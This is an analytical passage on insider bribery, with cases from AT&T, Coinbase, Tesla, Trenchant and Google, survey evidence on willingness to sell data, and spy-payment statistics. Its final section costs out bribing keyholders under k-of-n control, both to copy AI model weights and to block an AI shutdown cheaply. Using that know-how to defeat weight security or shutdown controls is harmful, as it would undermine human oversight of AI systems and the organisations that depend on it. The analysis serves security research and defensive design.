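Fahd's bribes at AT&T came to about $1 million over five years, and the alleged minimum in the Coinbase case was $500,000, so both would roughly fit the budget of the third category. An insider's place in the table also depends on who is backing him. Ding, acting for himself, belongs at SL3, but he would be much harder to guard against if he worked for a state agency that advised him on what to take and promised him a safe home afterwards, even with the same access and job title.

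In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began applying a stricter security standard, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aimed to protect model weights against criminals, corporate spies and most employees. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude two groups from the threats the standard covered: "sophisticated insiders", broadly those who already had or could request access to systems that handle the weights, and insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard therefore largely did not cover the employees a buyer would most want to bribe.

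Despite the exclusion, Anthropic had defences against such people. It said at the time that two people had to authorise access to the weights, a simple form of k-of-n control. A company can have a safeguard without being confident that it would stop a determined insider, and saying so is more informative than a general promise of strong security. Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

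Other developers also tied security to the abilities of their models. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* to recommend security levels, based on RAND's scale, for models with particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required stronger security controls for models rated "High" in capability. The companies set these commitments themselves, and outsiders have little means of checking how well they would work against an employee.

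Vetting staff before hiring them would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for more than a year when he first wrote to the recruiter and for three years when he uploaded the first files. Google would have needed to recheck employees it already trusted for signs such as an undeclared second job. Such checks are intrusive and can turn into suspicion of everyone with family or professional ties to China. Most of these people have done nothing wrong, and AI companies could not easily replace many of them.

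The number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how often outsiders succeed in bribing staff at AI companies. Google had closed its file on Ding three weeks before the tip arrived. Without the tip, its records would have shown only an engineer who uploaded some files, apologetically signed a form and left for another job. An employee who took a bribe and copied less might have left even less evidence, and a company that discovered the bribe could dismiss the employee quietly to avoid alarming customers and investors.

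## Offers that were refused, and what studies say about willingness to accept

In August 2020 a Tesla employee in Nevada turned down a $1 million offer and reported it to the company. Court records rarely include people who refuse, but surveys can measure how many people say they would accept. In a series of American studies, between 35 and 79 per cent of students said they would break medical privacy law for money, depending on the circumstances.

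### A million dollars at Tesla

Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, had met the Tesla employee years earlier. Fortune (2020) reported that he got back in touch on WhatsApp on 16 July 2020, and two weeks later travelled to San Francisco and drove to Nevada. The two men spent a few days sightseeing. On 3 August, according to an FBI affidavit quoted by the magazine Coffee or Die, Kriuchkov offered the employee $500,000 in cash or bitcoin for a "special project" on behalf of a "group". He later raised the offer to $1 million.

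The project was to put malware on the company's network so that Kriuchkov's associates could copy data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid. Kriuchkov promised to pay the employee after the malware was in place, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), and gave the employee a prepaid phone to keep in airplane mode until the payment went through. Prosecutors did not name the company, but SecurityWeek reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had confirmed on Twitter that Tesla was the target.

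The employee told Tesla about the offer, and Tesla promptly contacted the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's statement when Kriuchkov pleaded guilty. The employee kept meeting Kriuchkov as an informant, and the FBI monitored and recorded some of the meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Russian Man Offered Worker $1M to Sow Malware in Nevada* (2020). After agents contacted Kriuchkov, he drove overnight from Reno to Los Angeles and asked an acquaintance to buy him a plane ticket. The FBI arrested him in Los Angeles on 22 August.

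The group hoped to extort $4 million, so the $1 million Kriuchkov offered the employee was a quarter of the expected proceeds. Roque, the Brazilian technician, received less than 0.01% of what his buyers reportedly converted into cryptocurrency. But Kriuchkov's offer was only a promise, and Operation Zero paid Williams about a third of what it had promised him. If the Tesla employee expected to be paid the same fraction, the offer was worth about $325,000 to him.

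The offer may also have doubled after he began working with the FBI. If so, the higher figure indicates how much the buyers would offer a recruit who seemed hesitant, but not how much he would have accepted. We know only that $500,000 was not enough on 3 August, and perhaps he would have refused any sum.

The employee was a Russian-speaking immigrant who was not an American citizen. Security Affairs' *Russian national indicted for attempting to recruit Tesla employee to install malware* relayed the view that the buyers had researched carefully before choosing him. Kriuchkov presumably hoped that a shared background and an old acquaintance would make the man less reluctant. If Tesla had treated its Russian-born staff as the most likely traitors, it would have suspected the employee who protected it.

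His report helped Tesla more than a refusal would have, because Kriuchkov could have responded to a refusal by approaching a colleague. But reporting also took more effort, since it meant up to three weeks of meetings with a criminal who still saw him as a possible recruit. The acceptance condition does not explain why someone would make that extra effort.

### An approach to a BBC reporter

Kriuchkov took a considerable risk by travelling on his own passport to make his offer in person, while the people who approached Joe Tidy, a BBC correspondent who covers cybercrime, risked almost nothing. In July 2025 someone calling themselves Syndicate messaged Tidy on Signal, an encrypted chat service, and offered him 15 per cent of any ransom in return for access to his computer. Tidy recounts in *'You'll never need to work again'* that he consulted a senior editor and then played along to see how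 such deals work.

The recruiter, who shortened the name to Syn, claimed to represent Medusa, a group that rents its ransomware to other criminals. Syn soon raised the offer to 25 per cent of the ransom and predicted a ransom in the tens of millions. A $20 million ransom would have earned Tidy $5 million. Syn also offered to deposit half a bitcoin, about $55,000, as a guaranteed minimum once Tidy handed over his login details.

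Offering a share of the ransom costs the recruiter nothing if the attack fails or the victim refuses to pay, and it lets the recruiter mention millions to anyone at a large organisation. The $55,000 deposit is therefore a better measure of what the group was prepared to risk on Tidy, assuming it would have paid the deposit.

Syn seems to have known little about Tidy. Tidy thought the group had chosen him because it assumed he was technical and had high-level access to BBC systems, which he did not have. He was not sure Syn ever knew he was a journalist. Kriuchkov's group had spent more than five weeks on one employee, but a recruiter who works by message can try many people without choosing them carefully.

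After three days Tidy began to stall, and the group tried to break into his BBC account instead of paying for access. His phone filled with requests to approve a login, roughly one a minute. Attackers use this technique, known as MFA bombing, hoping the victim will eventually press "accept" by mistake or to make the requests stop. Tidy called the BBC's information security team, which disconnected him from all its systems as a precaution. Syn apologised that evening, said the team had been "testing" the login page and repeated the offer. When Tidy did not reply for several days, Syn deleted their account and disappeared.

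Tidy's conduct is poor evidence of how a typical employee would respond. He was reporting a story with an editor's knowledge, and accepting the bribe would have ended a career built on exposing such people. The episode is better evidence about buyers. Syn claimed that Medusa had made deals with insiders at a British healthcare company and an American emergency services provider, and told Tidy he would "be surprised at the number of employees who would provide us access". This may be true, but it may also be a recruiting pitch, since Sapatin allegedly told a colleague at AT&T much the same thing.

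Security companies have presented the approach to Tidy as part of a trend. Rapid7's *When the Call Comes from Inside* (2025) describes insider recruitment by ransomware groups as a rising threat. Rapid7 sells security products, so it benefits if customers are worried. Even an accurate count of recruitment adverts would be only a rough measure of how many buyers are looking, because one buyer can post the same advert in a dozen places, and it would not show how many employees answered.

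### The CrowdStrike screenshots

An insider at CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave hackers pictures of internal systems in 2025. A group called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published them on Telegram that November, after CrowdStrike had found and dismissed the insider. The company said the insider had "shared pictures of his computer screen externally" and that nobody had compromised its systems (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*).

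Accounts differ on whether the hackers paid the CrowdStrike insider or only agreed to. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the hackers confirmed they had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters* says they told reporters they had paid it. Both versions come from the hackers, who also reportedly tried to pass the screenshots off as proof of a technical break-in through another company's software. The agreement is the safer claim to accept, and no public evidence shows that the insider received any money.

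CrowdStrike did not say whether the insider was an employee or a contractor, so the $25,000 cannot be compared with a salary. It is ten times the highest reported offer to a support agent in Indore. The insider apparently agreed to it, though the Tesla employee refused an offer from Kriuchkov that was forty times as large. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but an observer could have predicted little from the size of these offers alone.

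### What students say they would take

Researchers at the University at Buffalo and other American universities tried to measure willingness to disclose private information for money by surveying students on an undergraduate information technology course in May 2018. *Good News and Bad News About Incentives* (Gaia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analyses 523 responses. The students, whose average age was 21, imagined themselves in jobs with access to private records protected by HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. For each of three situations, they gave the sum that would make it acceptable to hand over someone's information, or said that no sum would.

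About 46 per cent of respondents named a price in the role of a nurse's aide earning $30,000 a year, about 45 per cent in the role of an insurance worker earning $60,000, and 35 per cent in the role of a doctor earning $200,000. Prices ranged from $1,000 to more than $10 million.

Two further scenarios added a personal emergency. In one, the student's mother would die without a $100,000 treatment that insurance did not cover, and a media outlet offered that amount for a politician's medical records. In the other, a best friend needed a $50,000 air ambulance, and the outlet wanted a reality television star's records. About 79 per cent said they would take the money for their mother and 65 per cent for their friend.

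The students also estimated their chance of being caught in each scenario. The percentages below come from the study's published counts.

| Chance of being caught, in the student's opinion | Nurse's aide: named a price | Mother's treatment: accepted $100,000 | Friend's air ambulance: accepted $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent or less | 74% | 91% | 74% |
| 50 per cent | 59% | 86% | 68% |
| 75 per cent | 40% | 84% | 72% |
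| 93 per cent or more | 14% | 65% | 55% |

In the nurse's aide scenario, willingness falls steeply as detection becomes more likely, as the acceptance condition predicts, but it falls much less in the emergency scenarios. Of the 280 students who would not sell a patient's information at any price as a nurse's aide, 194 would sell the politician's records to save their mother. Only 74 of the 523 students refused in every scenario.

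Half the students in the study first read short accounts of real people whom courts had fined or imprisoned for privacy violations. The accounts made no measurable difference to how likely the students thought they were to be caught, so employers may find it hard to deter bribes by convincing staff that they will be caught. The link between fear of being caught and refusal might also run the other way, since someone who has already decided to refuse may justify it by saying that detection is nearly certain.

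The emergencies do not isolate financial need either. Saving a life changes the morality of the act as well as the value of the money, so m in the acceptance condition falls while b becomes worth more. A student who would break the law for a dying mother might not do so to pay off a credit card.

Later studies used more ordinary kinds of financial trouble. Gaia, Sanders and colleagues' *The Interaction of Dark Traits with the Perceptions of Apprehension*, presented in 2022, asked 303 students to imagine being a hospital computer technician on $50,000. The technician had a mortgage and school fees to pay and would lose the job next month because of the pandemic. By the published counts, 201 students, or 66 per cent, named a price for a famous patient's information. One sentence in the paper gives 46 per cent, which does not fit the counts. Among those who put their chance of being caught at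 93 per cent or more, 42 per cent still named a price, three times the share for the nurse's aide. The samples and scenarios differ, but the result makes sense, because the threat of dismissal can't deter people who are about to lose their jobs anyway.

Amo, Sanders and colleagues, in *Economic Incentives and Perceptions as Critical Factors for Understanding Insider Hacking Behavior*, published in 2024, tested the effect of pay. They randomly assigned 523 students an imaginary salary of $30,000, $55,000 or $100,000 in a similar job, with a large student loan, a rent increase and credit cards at their limit. Overall, 306 students (58 per cent) named a price and 41 per cent said they would never sell. Ten per cent would have done it for less than $10,000. (An online abstract of the paper by Amo and colleagues gives 42 per cent as the share who named a price, which is close to the share who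 refused and may be a slip.)

The average price was about $2.2 million at the lowest salary and $3.3 million at the highest. The extra $70,000 a year added about $1.1 million to the price, or nearly 16 years of the difference in pay. This supports the idea that people with more to lose ask for more money, but the averages are rough. The researchers calculated them from the midpoints of broad price bands, and a few students who wanted enormous sums raised them. The difference between the averages was not statistically significant by the usual standard, but the difference in the bands students chose was.

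*Privacy has a price* (University at Buffalo, January 2026) said that "many industry insiders" would sell health data, citing the same 58 per cent. The figure probably comes from the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. The people surveyed were undergraduates, not industry insiders.

### Why a stated price differs from a real one

The medical privacy studies almost certainly overstate how many working professionals would sell data. In a pilot for the 2020 study, Gaia and colleagues questioned 64 medical residents and 32 business executives studying for an MBA. Only six of the 96 named a price, ranging from $50,000 to $1 billion. The researchers used undergraduates for the main study partly because they suspected that people with high status were hiding their true views to look good.

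They may be right, but the residents and executives also had careers to lose and probably knew the law better, which are both reasons to refuse sincerely. Engineers at a technology company have more in common with this group than with 21-year-olds who received extra exam marks for filling in a questionnaire. The researchers revised the questionnaire after the pilot, so the wording may explain part of the gap between 6 per cent and 46 per cent.

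*Accenture Cyber Security Survey* (Sjouwerman, 2018) describes a survey by the consultancy Accenture of 912 people who actually worked in healthcare. Eighteen per cent said they would be willing to sell confidential data, some for as little as $500 to $1,000. That share falls between the previous two figures. The survey is weak evidence, because it reached the public through companies that sell security advice and training.

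Many students also refused in effect, by naming a price no buyer would pay. In the scenario where a nurse's aide is offered money for one patient's file, 85 of the 243 students who named a price wanted more than $1 million. Only 96 of all 523 students (about 18 per cent) would have done it for less than $100,000, and 43 (8 per cent) for less than $10,000. These shares are a better guide to what a buyer might achieve than the 46 per cent who named any price.

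Other differences could make real employees easier to bribe than the students' answers suggest. The students saw the whole crime at once and had time to name a comfortable sum, whereas Roque's buyers drew him in by stages. The students also greatly overestimated the risk. Half thought that a doctor who sold a patient's information was at least 93 per cent likely to be caught, but Gaia and colleagues found only 11 cases on the Justice Department's website in which privacy violations had led to fines and jail. An insider with several years in a job may know better how rarely anyone checks, and so accept less.

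But a real offer also raises doubts that a questionnaire leaves out. The person making it may be a fraud, a police officer or a criminal who will never pay. Tidy told Syn that, for all he knew, he was talking to children or to someone trying to entrap him. It is therefore unclear whether stated prices are on average higher or lower than the bribes people would actually accept, even for the students who gave them.

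### What American spies were paid

Espionage cases give a longer record of what insiders received. PERSEREC, a US defence research centre that studies personnel trustworthiness, keeps a database, compiled from press reports and scholarship, of Americans known to have spied against their country. Its 2008 study, by Katherine Herbig, covered 173 people since 1947. Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017) extended the record to 2015.

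By 2008, most spies who had begun after 1990 had received no payment. The Washington Times (2008) reported that only five of these 37 spies were known to have been paid. None of the 11 identified since 2000 had been paid, although five of them had hoped to be. The Federation of American Scientists (2008) put the unpaid share since 1990 at 80 per cent, or about 30 of the 37, which would leave about two for whom payment is unknown.

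PERSEREC concluded that money had declined as a primary motive for spying but was still common. In the 1980s, 74 per cent of spies acted solely for money, according to Washingtonian. Almost half of those who began after 1990 showed allegiance to a foreign country or cause, whereas about a fifth of spies before 1990 had acted from ideology.

Some of these spies wanted money and did not get it, perhaps because the authorities arrested them before a buyer could pay. The share who went unpaid therefore partly reflects how quickly counter-intelligence officers caught people, and it does not show that most would have worked for nothing. Higher pay might have done little to deter those who did act from loyalty.

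Two-thirds of the spies since 1990 volunteered, as Williams did at Trenchant. Many of the spies held government security clearances and had passed background checks that few software firms attempt, so the comparison with technology companies is loose. If anything, this makes their cases more worrying for companies that rely on vetting.

### Acceptance and report rates

An acceptance rate is the number of people who take a bribe divided by the number approached, and only the buyers know how many people they approach. Employers hear about approaches that staff report, but not about those that staff accept or decline without reporting. Surveys have a known number of participants but involve no real offers. None of this evidence therefore gives an acceptance rate for technology staff.

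The surveys allow a rough guess for other groups. About a fifth of students and health workers say they would consider selling a record for a sum that a buyer might realistically pay, as do perhaps one in twenty residents and executives. If even one in twenty support agents at a large centre would accept, a buyer who could approach all of them would find several. In a small team of highly paid engineers, the same rate might mean that nobody would accept, and there is no good reason to assume that the rate is the same.

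The probability that an employee will report an offer is even harder to estimate. The medical privacy studies asked students what they would take but not whether they would tell anyone about the offer. The Tesla employee reported his offer, and someone probably reported Sapatin's alleged approach at AT&T. But these approaches are known largely because somebody reported them, so they can't show how often people stay silent. An employee who has declined an offer may see little to gain from a report that could bring interviews, suspicion or retaliation.

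A company could try to measure both rates by sending its own staff fake offers, much as many companies send fake phishing emails to see who clicks. The offers would have to be convincing, and many employees would resent being tempted to commit a crime. The tests would also change the behaviour they were meant to measure, though usefully, because employees who think any offer might come from their own security team have a good reason to report the next one, even if it is real.

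## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers the insiders who acted for a buyer or for themselves. Time to discovery is the time from the insider's first known act until an employer, a victim or the police noticed the theft or confronted the insider.

| Insider | Route | Price | Months of pay | What was obtained | Damage ratio | How discovered | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
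| Abouammo, Twitter partnerships manager | Bribery | $320,000 to $342,000, partly after he left | Unknown | Private details of two accounts (inferred) | None | Probably the inquiry into Alzabarah | Under 4 years |
| Alzabarah, Twitter engineer | Career (alleged) | A job with the prince's foundation | Unknown | Details of dozens to thousands of users (alleged) | None | Outside warning | 6 months |
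| AT&T call-centre workers | Bribery, often through colleagues | $921,700 to three workers | Unknown | 1.9 million unlocked phones | About 200 | Surge in unlock requests | About 15 months |
| Coinbase support agents, India | Bribery | At least $500,000 in total (alleged) | 3.6 to 5, for the highest reported offer to one agent | Records of 69,461 customers, including any taken at other suppliers | About 620 (bribes alleged) | An agent caught photographing her screen | 4 months (alleged start) |
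| Roque, C&M technician | Bribery | 15,000 reais (about $2,800) | Unknown; about 10 at the minimum wage | A way to the banks' reserves | About 36,000, counting one bank | Call from another bank | Under 4 months; 2 hours from the first transfer |
| Williams, Trenchant manager | Volunteered | $1.3 million of $4 million promised | 20, at his 2024 pay | Eight hacking tools | 9 to 27 | A tool turned up with a foreign broker | 2.5 years |
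| Ding, Google engineer | Career, on his own initiative | No payment known | None | 1,255 documents, 105 of them alleged trade secrets | None | Outside tip | 19 months |

Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule, especially since all of these schemes were discovered. But they are enough to test some rules that sound plausible.

### Price and what the insider could lose

The acceptance condition ties an insider's minimum price to what they could lose. Roque and the Coinbase agents fit this well, since their prices were similar even though his login could be used to reach bank reserves and theirs only customer records. All of them had modest jobs and were poorly placed to know what the buyer would earn.

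The agents fit less well if buyers really paid $200 a photograph, because fear of dismissal can hardly explain a price that high.

The AT&T workers also received more than one might expect for people who probably had little seniority to lose. Brian Moran, then the US attorney in Seattle, described them as "young workers" in a U.S. Department of Justice statement, yet the best-paid allegedly received $428,500. But Fahd needed their help for years, and a worker who breaks the rules every week can expect to lose the job eventually and might reasonably want enough to replace a salary. Roque only had to be paid for two brief favours.

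Williams is the clearest exception. His known contracts ranged from $240,000 to $2 million. He had more to lose by the time of his last sale, because Trenchant had made him general manager eight months earlier, but that contract was worth only a quarter of the largest one he had signed before his promotion. He also had a long career at stake throughout, since he began working for Australian intelligence around 2007, according to the national security website Lawfare. His prices varied with the tools, as one would expect when selling to a broker that published what it would pay.

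Abouammo's case is harder to judge because his salary is not public. Binasaker sent him three transfers of $100,000, two of them after he had left Twitter and had no job there to lose. Those two seem to count against the claim, but they may have been late payment for earlier help. He was also not the only person who could open the @mujtahidd account, so he had less bargaining power than the price suggests. Perhaps Binasaker, a prince's aide with plenty of money, saw no reason to haggle, especially since approaching a second employee would have added to the risk of exposure.

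An insider's potential losses therefore seem to matter most when the insider can't tell what the access is worth and the buyer can easily find someone else. They are a poor guide when the stolen product has a known market price, so an employer in Trenchant's position would learn more from a broker's price list than from its own payroll.

### Money, career and loyalty

Cash was the main inducement in five of the seven cases. The exceptions were Alzabarah and Ding, who were both pursuing careers in their home countries. No specific bribe to either is known.

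Career and financial motives can overlap. Ding's offer came with a salary and stock, and a successful company could have made him rich. The distinction still matters to an employer because there was no secret payment to find. While he was copying the files, a search of his bank account for unexplained deposits would probably have found nothing, but a check for undeclared outside work might have exposed him.

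The evidence for loyalty is weaker than the evidence for ambition. Alzabarah was a Saudi citizen who wanted to work in Saudi Arabia, but that is also true of many people who would never betray an employer. Ding could equally have appealed to Chinese policy to help his business. Judge Chhabria called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That sounds more like someone improvising a career move than an agent following a state's instructions, though states sometimes recruit disorganised people.

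The Twitter case offers the best comparison of inducements because the same buyer dealt with both insiders. Abouammo, an American citizen, got a watch and cash, while Alzabarah got a job with a prince's foundation in his home country. That job would presumably have been worth much less to Abouammo, who was starting a business in Seattle. A state can offer money or a career, depending on which the recruit values more, while few criminal groups can offer a respectable career.

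Payment may also be over-represented in these cases because it leaves evidence. The FBI confronted Williams with receipts for his cryptocurrency payments, and bank transfers helped convict Abouammo. An employee who copies files because they believe in a cause leaves no payment records. In the American espionage cases that PERSEREC studied, most spies who began after 1990 were not paid, so five in seven may not be the true share among technology staff.

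### Unneeded access and unread logs

In four of the cases, the employer could probably have removed the crucial access without stopping anyone from doing their job. Prosecutors alleged that Alzabarah's work never required users' private details. AT&T's software let call-centre staff unlock ineligible phones. The thieves started with Roque's login and went on to reach the banks' signing keys. Williams could see records of his colleagues' activity on the secure network.

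The other three needed much of the access they misused. Abouammo's role came with the tool that displayed private data, as Collins (2026) notes, and he was supposed to handle complaints about impostors. Support agents had to open customer accounts, and Ding had to read technical documents. Least privilege could not have removed this access altogether, but it could have tied access to a task. For example, an agent could have been able to open a record only while handling that customer's enquiry.

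None of these cases clearly depended on permissions that an employee had kept after changing jobs, a common concern for security teams. As far as the public record shows, the excess access was part of the job from the start, so a yearly search for forgotten accounts would probably have missed it.

Bulk copying should be easier to spot, but the volume varied widely between cases. The malware in the AT&T case sent requests milliseconds apart, and an agent in Indore allegedly photographed up to 200 records a day. Ding's main uploads ran from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. That averages fewer than four documents a day, although he copied many in bursts. Abouammo opened the @mujtahidd account on seven days in about ten weeks. An alert sensitive enough to flag him would also have constantly flagged honest colleagues.

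Shared or stolen credentials make logs even less useful, because logs identify the login used, not the person using it. In 2013 AT&T traced the suspicious requests to two workers' logins within about five months of the first malware. The later stage, which also used the logins of employees Fahd had not bribed, lasted almost three years, though he may also have slowed the requests. In Brazil, banks had shared their signing keys with C&M, so the central bank could not tell the thieves' orders from the banks' own. Ding exploited a similar weakness more crudely by having an intern swipe his badge.

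Every case fits the claim that nobody was watching, but this is almost guaranteed, because insiders whom monitoring stops on the first day rarely end up in a trial or a news story. It's more informative that Twitter and Google had logs good enough to reconstruct what happened but didn't read them closely until they got a tip from outside.

### Recruitment through colleagues

The AT&T case is the best-documented example of a scheme that grew because employees recruited their coworkers. The customers suing TaskUs allege that something similar happened in Indore, which the company denies. If TaskUs is right, the Indore scheme may have grown mainly because the buyers kept looking for more agents themselves.

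The Twitter case falls in between, since Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to Saudi officials but may only have meant to help him find a job. Roque, Williams and Ding had no known insider partners in the theft itself. Ding's intern helped hide his absence, but nobody has suggested that the intern knew about the files.

In the schemes that spread, many employees held the same access and the buyer gained from each additional recruit. With more recruits, Fahd could unlock more phones and data buyers could collect more records. Operation Zero, however, needed only one copy of each exploit, so a second thief at Trenchant would have been useful only for tools Williams couldn't reach, and he could reach almost everything.

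Each new recruit also adds another person who might talk. AT&T learned enough about one alleged approach to describe it in a lawsuit, and investigators probably found Abouammo through his link to Alzabarah. Colleagues are therefore much more likely to expose a scheme that needs many insiders than to expose someone like Williams, who had no reason to tell anybody.

### What ended the schemes

How quickly a theft was discovered depended heavily on whether the victim could see that something was missing. Money left BMP's account at 2.03 am, and another bank telephoned within two hours. Trenchant still had its exploits after Williams sold them, and the theft went unnoticed for two and a half years. Google also still had its documents, and that theft went unnoticed for 19 months.

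Outside information exposed the thefts at Twitter, Google, Trenchant and C&M. Internal monitoring exposed the first AT&T malware, and Coinbase says its own monitoring detected some improper access. The insiders at AT&T and Coinbase worked in offices where managers could compare many people doing the same job. Managers had fewer obvious comparisons for Roque's commands at C&M and Williams's downloads at Trenchant.

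Stopping one method did not necessarily stop the buyer. Fahd adapted when AT&T changed its unlocking procedure and again when it found his malware. The public record does not show what ended the unlocking in 2017, the year American prosecutors indicted him.

Coinbase already knew about the first theft when it received the ransom demand, but the demand led the company to tell the public. The buyers might have kept the campaign quiet for longer if they had settled for what they could take from customers.

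Police were much more successful than company investigators at identifying the insider. Brazilian police arrested Roque three days after the theft. Trenchant's inquiry missed Williams, who oversaw it, and the FBI obtained his confession ten months after the leak came to light. An internal inquiry is a poor defence if the suspect can supervise it, even though it may be quick and well informed.

### Punishment for insiders and buyers

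Four people who sold or stole access have gone to prison after a conviction, although Abouammo's 42-month sentence has since been vacated.

| Insider | Known outcome for the insider | Known outcome for the buyer or backer |
|---|---|---|
| Abouammo | 42 months in prison, later vacated; resentencing listed | Binasaker: no known charge |
| Alzabarah | Indicted; beyond reach in Saudi Arabia | Binasaker: no known charge |
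| AT&T workers | 18 months for Sapatin; probation for two others | Fahd: 12 years |
| Coinbase agents | Dismissals; one former agent arrested | No data buyer publicly identified |
| Roque | Arrested; no trial outcome known | Two suspected launderers arrested; recruiter unidentified |
| Williams | 87 months; $11.3 million restitution | Operation Zero and its owner sanctioned |
| Ding | One day less than a year | MiraclePlus sanctioned; it denies investing |

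Fahd is the only buyer in the table known to have gone to prison. His sentence was eight times as long as Sapatin's, which makes sense because he organised the scheme and kept much of the profit. But American authorities might never have tried him if he had stayed in Pakistan. Insiders are usually easier to arrest because they have to work where the access is, although Alzabarah avoided arrest by leaving the country with a state's help.

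Sanctions reach buyers who cannot be arrested, but they are a much lighter punishment than prison. They can also be limited by date. The State Department's finding against Ding's company concerns thefts on or after 5 January 2023, the Associated Press reported, but Ding had uploaded nearly 600 files by the end of July 2022. The two sets of sanctions also punish different conduct, since Operation Zero bought stolen tools and MiraclePlus is accused of backing a founder who had already taken the files.

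The insiders' sentences do not follow the value of their access in any simple way. Federal guidelines recommended 70 to 87 months for most of Abouammo's offences. Ding's recommended range was zero to six months, and Judge Chhabria told him that this range did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft, NDTV Profit reported. Each of Ding's seven trade-secret convictions carried a maximum of ten years, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, so maximum penalties are a poor guide to the likely punishment.

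The insiders also differed in how far they cooperated. The bribed AT&T workers pleaded guilty, and three helped the prosecution. Abouammo's lawyers discussed a possible plea deal with prosecutors in early 2020. After the talks failed, prosecutors added 19 fraud, conspiracy and money-laundering counts, according to the appeal opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court record. An insider who confesses early can therefore expect to lose less than one who fights the case. That incentive to confess also gives the buyer a reason to limit what recruits learn.

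Punishment came slowly even in the cases that ended in prison. Courts sentenced Williams almost four years after his first sale and Ding more than four years after his first upload.

### Why the damage ratios cannot be ranked

The ratios of losses to bribes in the table range from about 9 at Trenchant to 36,000 in Brazil. Their order is mostly meaningless as a ranking of harm per dollar of bribes, because the definitions of loss differ so much. AT&T counted money customers failed to pay for their phones. Coinbase counted repairs and reimbursements, some of which it chose to pay. The Brazilian ratio counts money stolen from one institution, before any recovery.

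The table gives no ratio for Twitter because the company's loss is unknown. A court did calculate a "loss" of $242,000 for sentencing Abouammo, which was the sum of two transfers and the watch, according to the appeal memorandum reproduced by FlawFinder, a legal research site. But the court used this part of the bribe as a substitute for Twitter's loss, so dividing it by the total paid to Abouammo would compare the bribe with itself. The resulting ratio of about 0.7 would wrongly suggest that Twitter lost less than Saudi Arabia paid.

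The bribe totals are also inconsistent. The $1.3 million for Williams is what he received, and using the $4 million he was promised would cut the ratio of damage to bribes by about two-thirds. His $35 million estimate of the damage covered two tools, while the payments covered eight. Coinbase's costs include harm from agents at any supplier, but the alleged $500,000 in bribes went only to TaskUs employees.

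These choices can reverse the ranking of the cases. Coinbase's ratio is about three times AT&T's in the table, but it would fall well below AT&T's if the bribes came to $200 for every affected customer. Nobody has alleged bribes on that scale, but only the buyers know how much they paid in total.

The Brazilian case has by far the highest ratio under any reasonable count. Even after subtracting the 160 million reais that BMP recovered, the ratio is about 25,000, roughly 40 times Coinbase's. A gap that large reflects a real difference in what the access could do, but it does not mean that the buyers' profits differed by the same factor.

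## What it would cost to corrupt several AI keyholders

The thieves in Brazil needed only one technician. If a company requires more than one person to approve a protected action, as Anthropic does for access to its model weights, a buyer has to corrupt more than one person. How much the rule adds to the buyer's costs depends heavily on whether the buyer wants the action approved or blocked.

### Forcing an action and blocking one

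Under k-of-n control, an action goes ahead once any k of the n keyholders approve it. A buyer who wants to force an unauthorised action, such as copying a model's weights, must corrupt k holders and will look for the k cheapest. Blocking a legitimate action, such as a shutdown, takes n − k + 1 corrupt holders, because that leaves only k − 1 honest ones to approve it.

The two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed number of holders, a rule that makes misuse harder makes obstruction easier. The table is for five holders, each with the same $300,000 threshold as the hypothetical engineer in the first section.

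| Rule | Cost of forcing an action | Cost of blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
| 2-of-5 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| 3-of-5 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| 4-of-5 | $1.2 million | $600,000 |
| 5-of-5 | $1.5 million | $300,000 |

The last row resembles some proposals for controlling AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schemes in which a training run could start only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. A single corrupted holder could stop any run. Adding holders can raise both the cost of forcing an approval and the cost of blocking one. Under a 5-of-9 rule, each would be $1.5 million, provided the new holders were as hard to corrupt as the old ones.

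Real holders would have different prices. Suppose the five would accept $50,000, $100,000, $300,000, $500,000 and $1 million. The average is $390,000, but under a 3-of-5 rule a buyer who knew the prices could force or block an action for $450,000, the total for the cheapest three. Under 4-of-5, blocking would cost only $150,000, the total for the cheapest two. Replacing the $50,000 holder with someone more reliable would do more good than finding another holder whose price is $1 million.

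Bribing holders to block a shutdown probably costs less than these figures. A holder who approves a theft leaves a signature, while one who blocks a shutdown can claim that the evidence was weak, or not answer the phone. If that cuts the engineer's chance of punishment from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the $300,000 threshold falls to $30,000. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a buyer could then prevent a shutdown by bribing two holders for a total of $60,000.

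Inaction might not look unusual. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, coded by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. He doesn't attribute this to bribery. He also argues that US law has not settled who may halt an AI system that is already operating. Of the forty governance instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe and Asia, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. Where no rule exists, a buyer who wants delay may need to corrupt only one executive whose decision everyone else is waiting for.

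An organisation can reverse the default by making permission expire. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building security blocks throughout AI chips to control whether the chips may run, and suggests that several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use them. If four of five holders had to renew a system's licence every week, a buyer who wanted to keep a dangerous system running would need four holders to sign, instead of two to stay silent. The drawback is that two corrupt holders could switch off a useful system by not signing. That risk is the better one to accept if the organisation can safely restart the system the next day.

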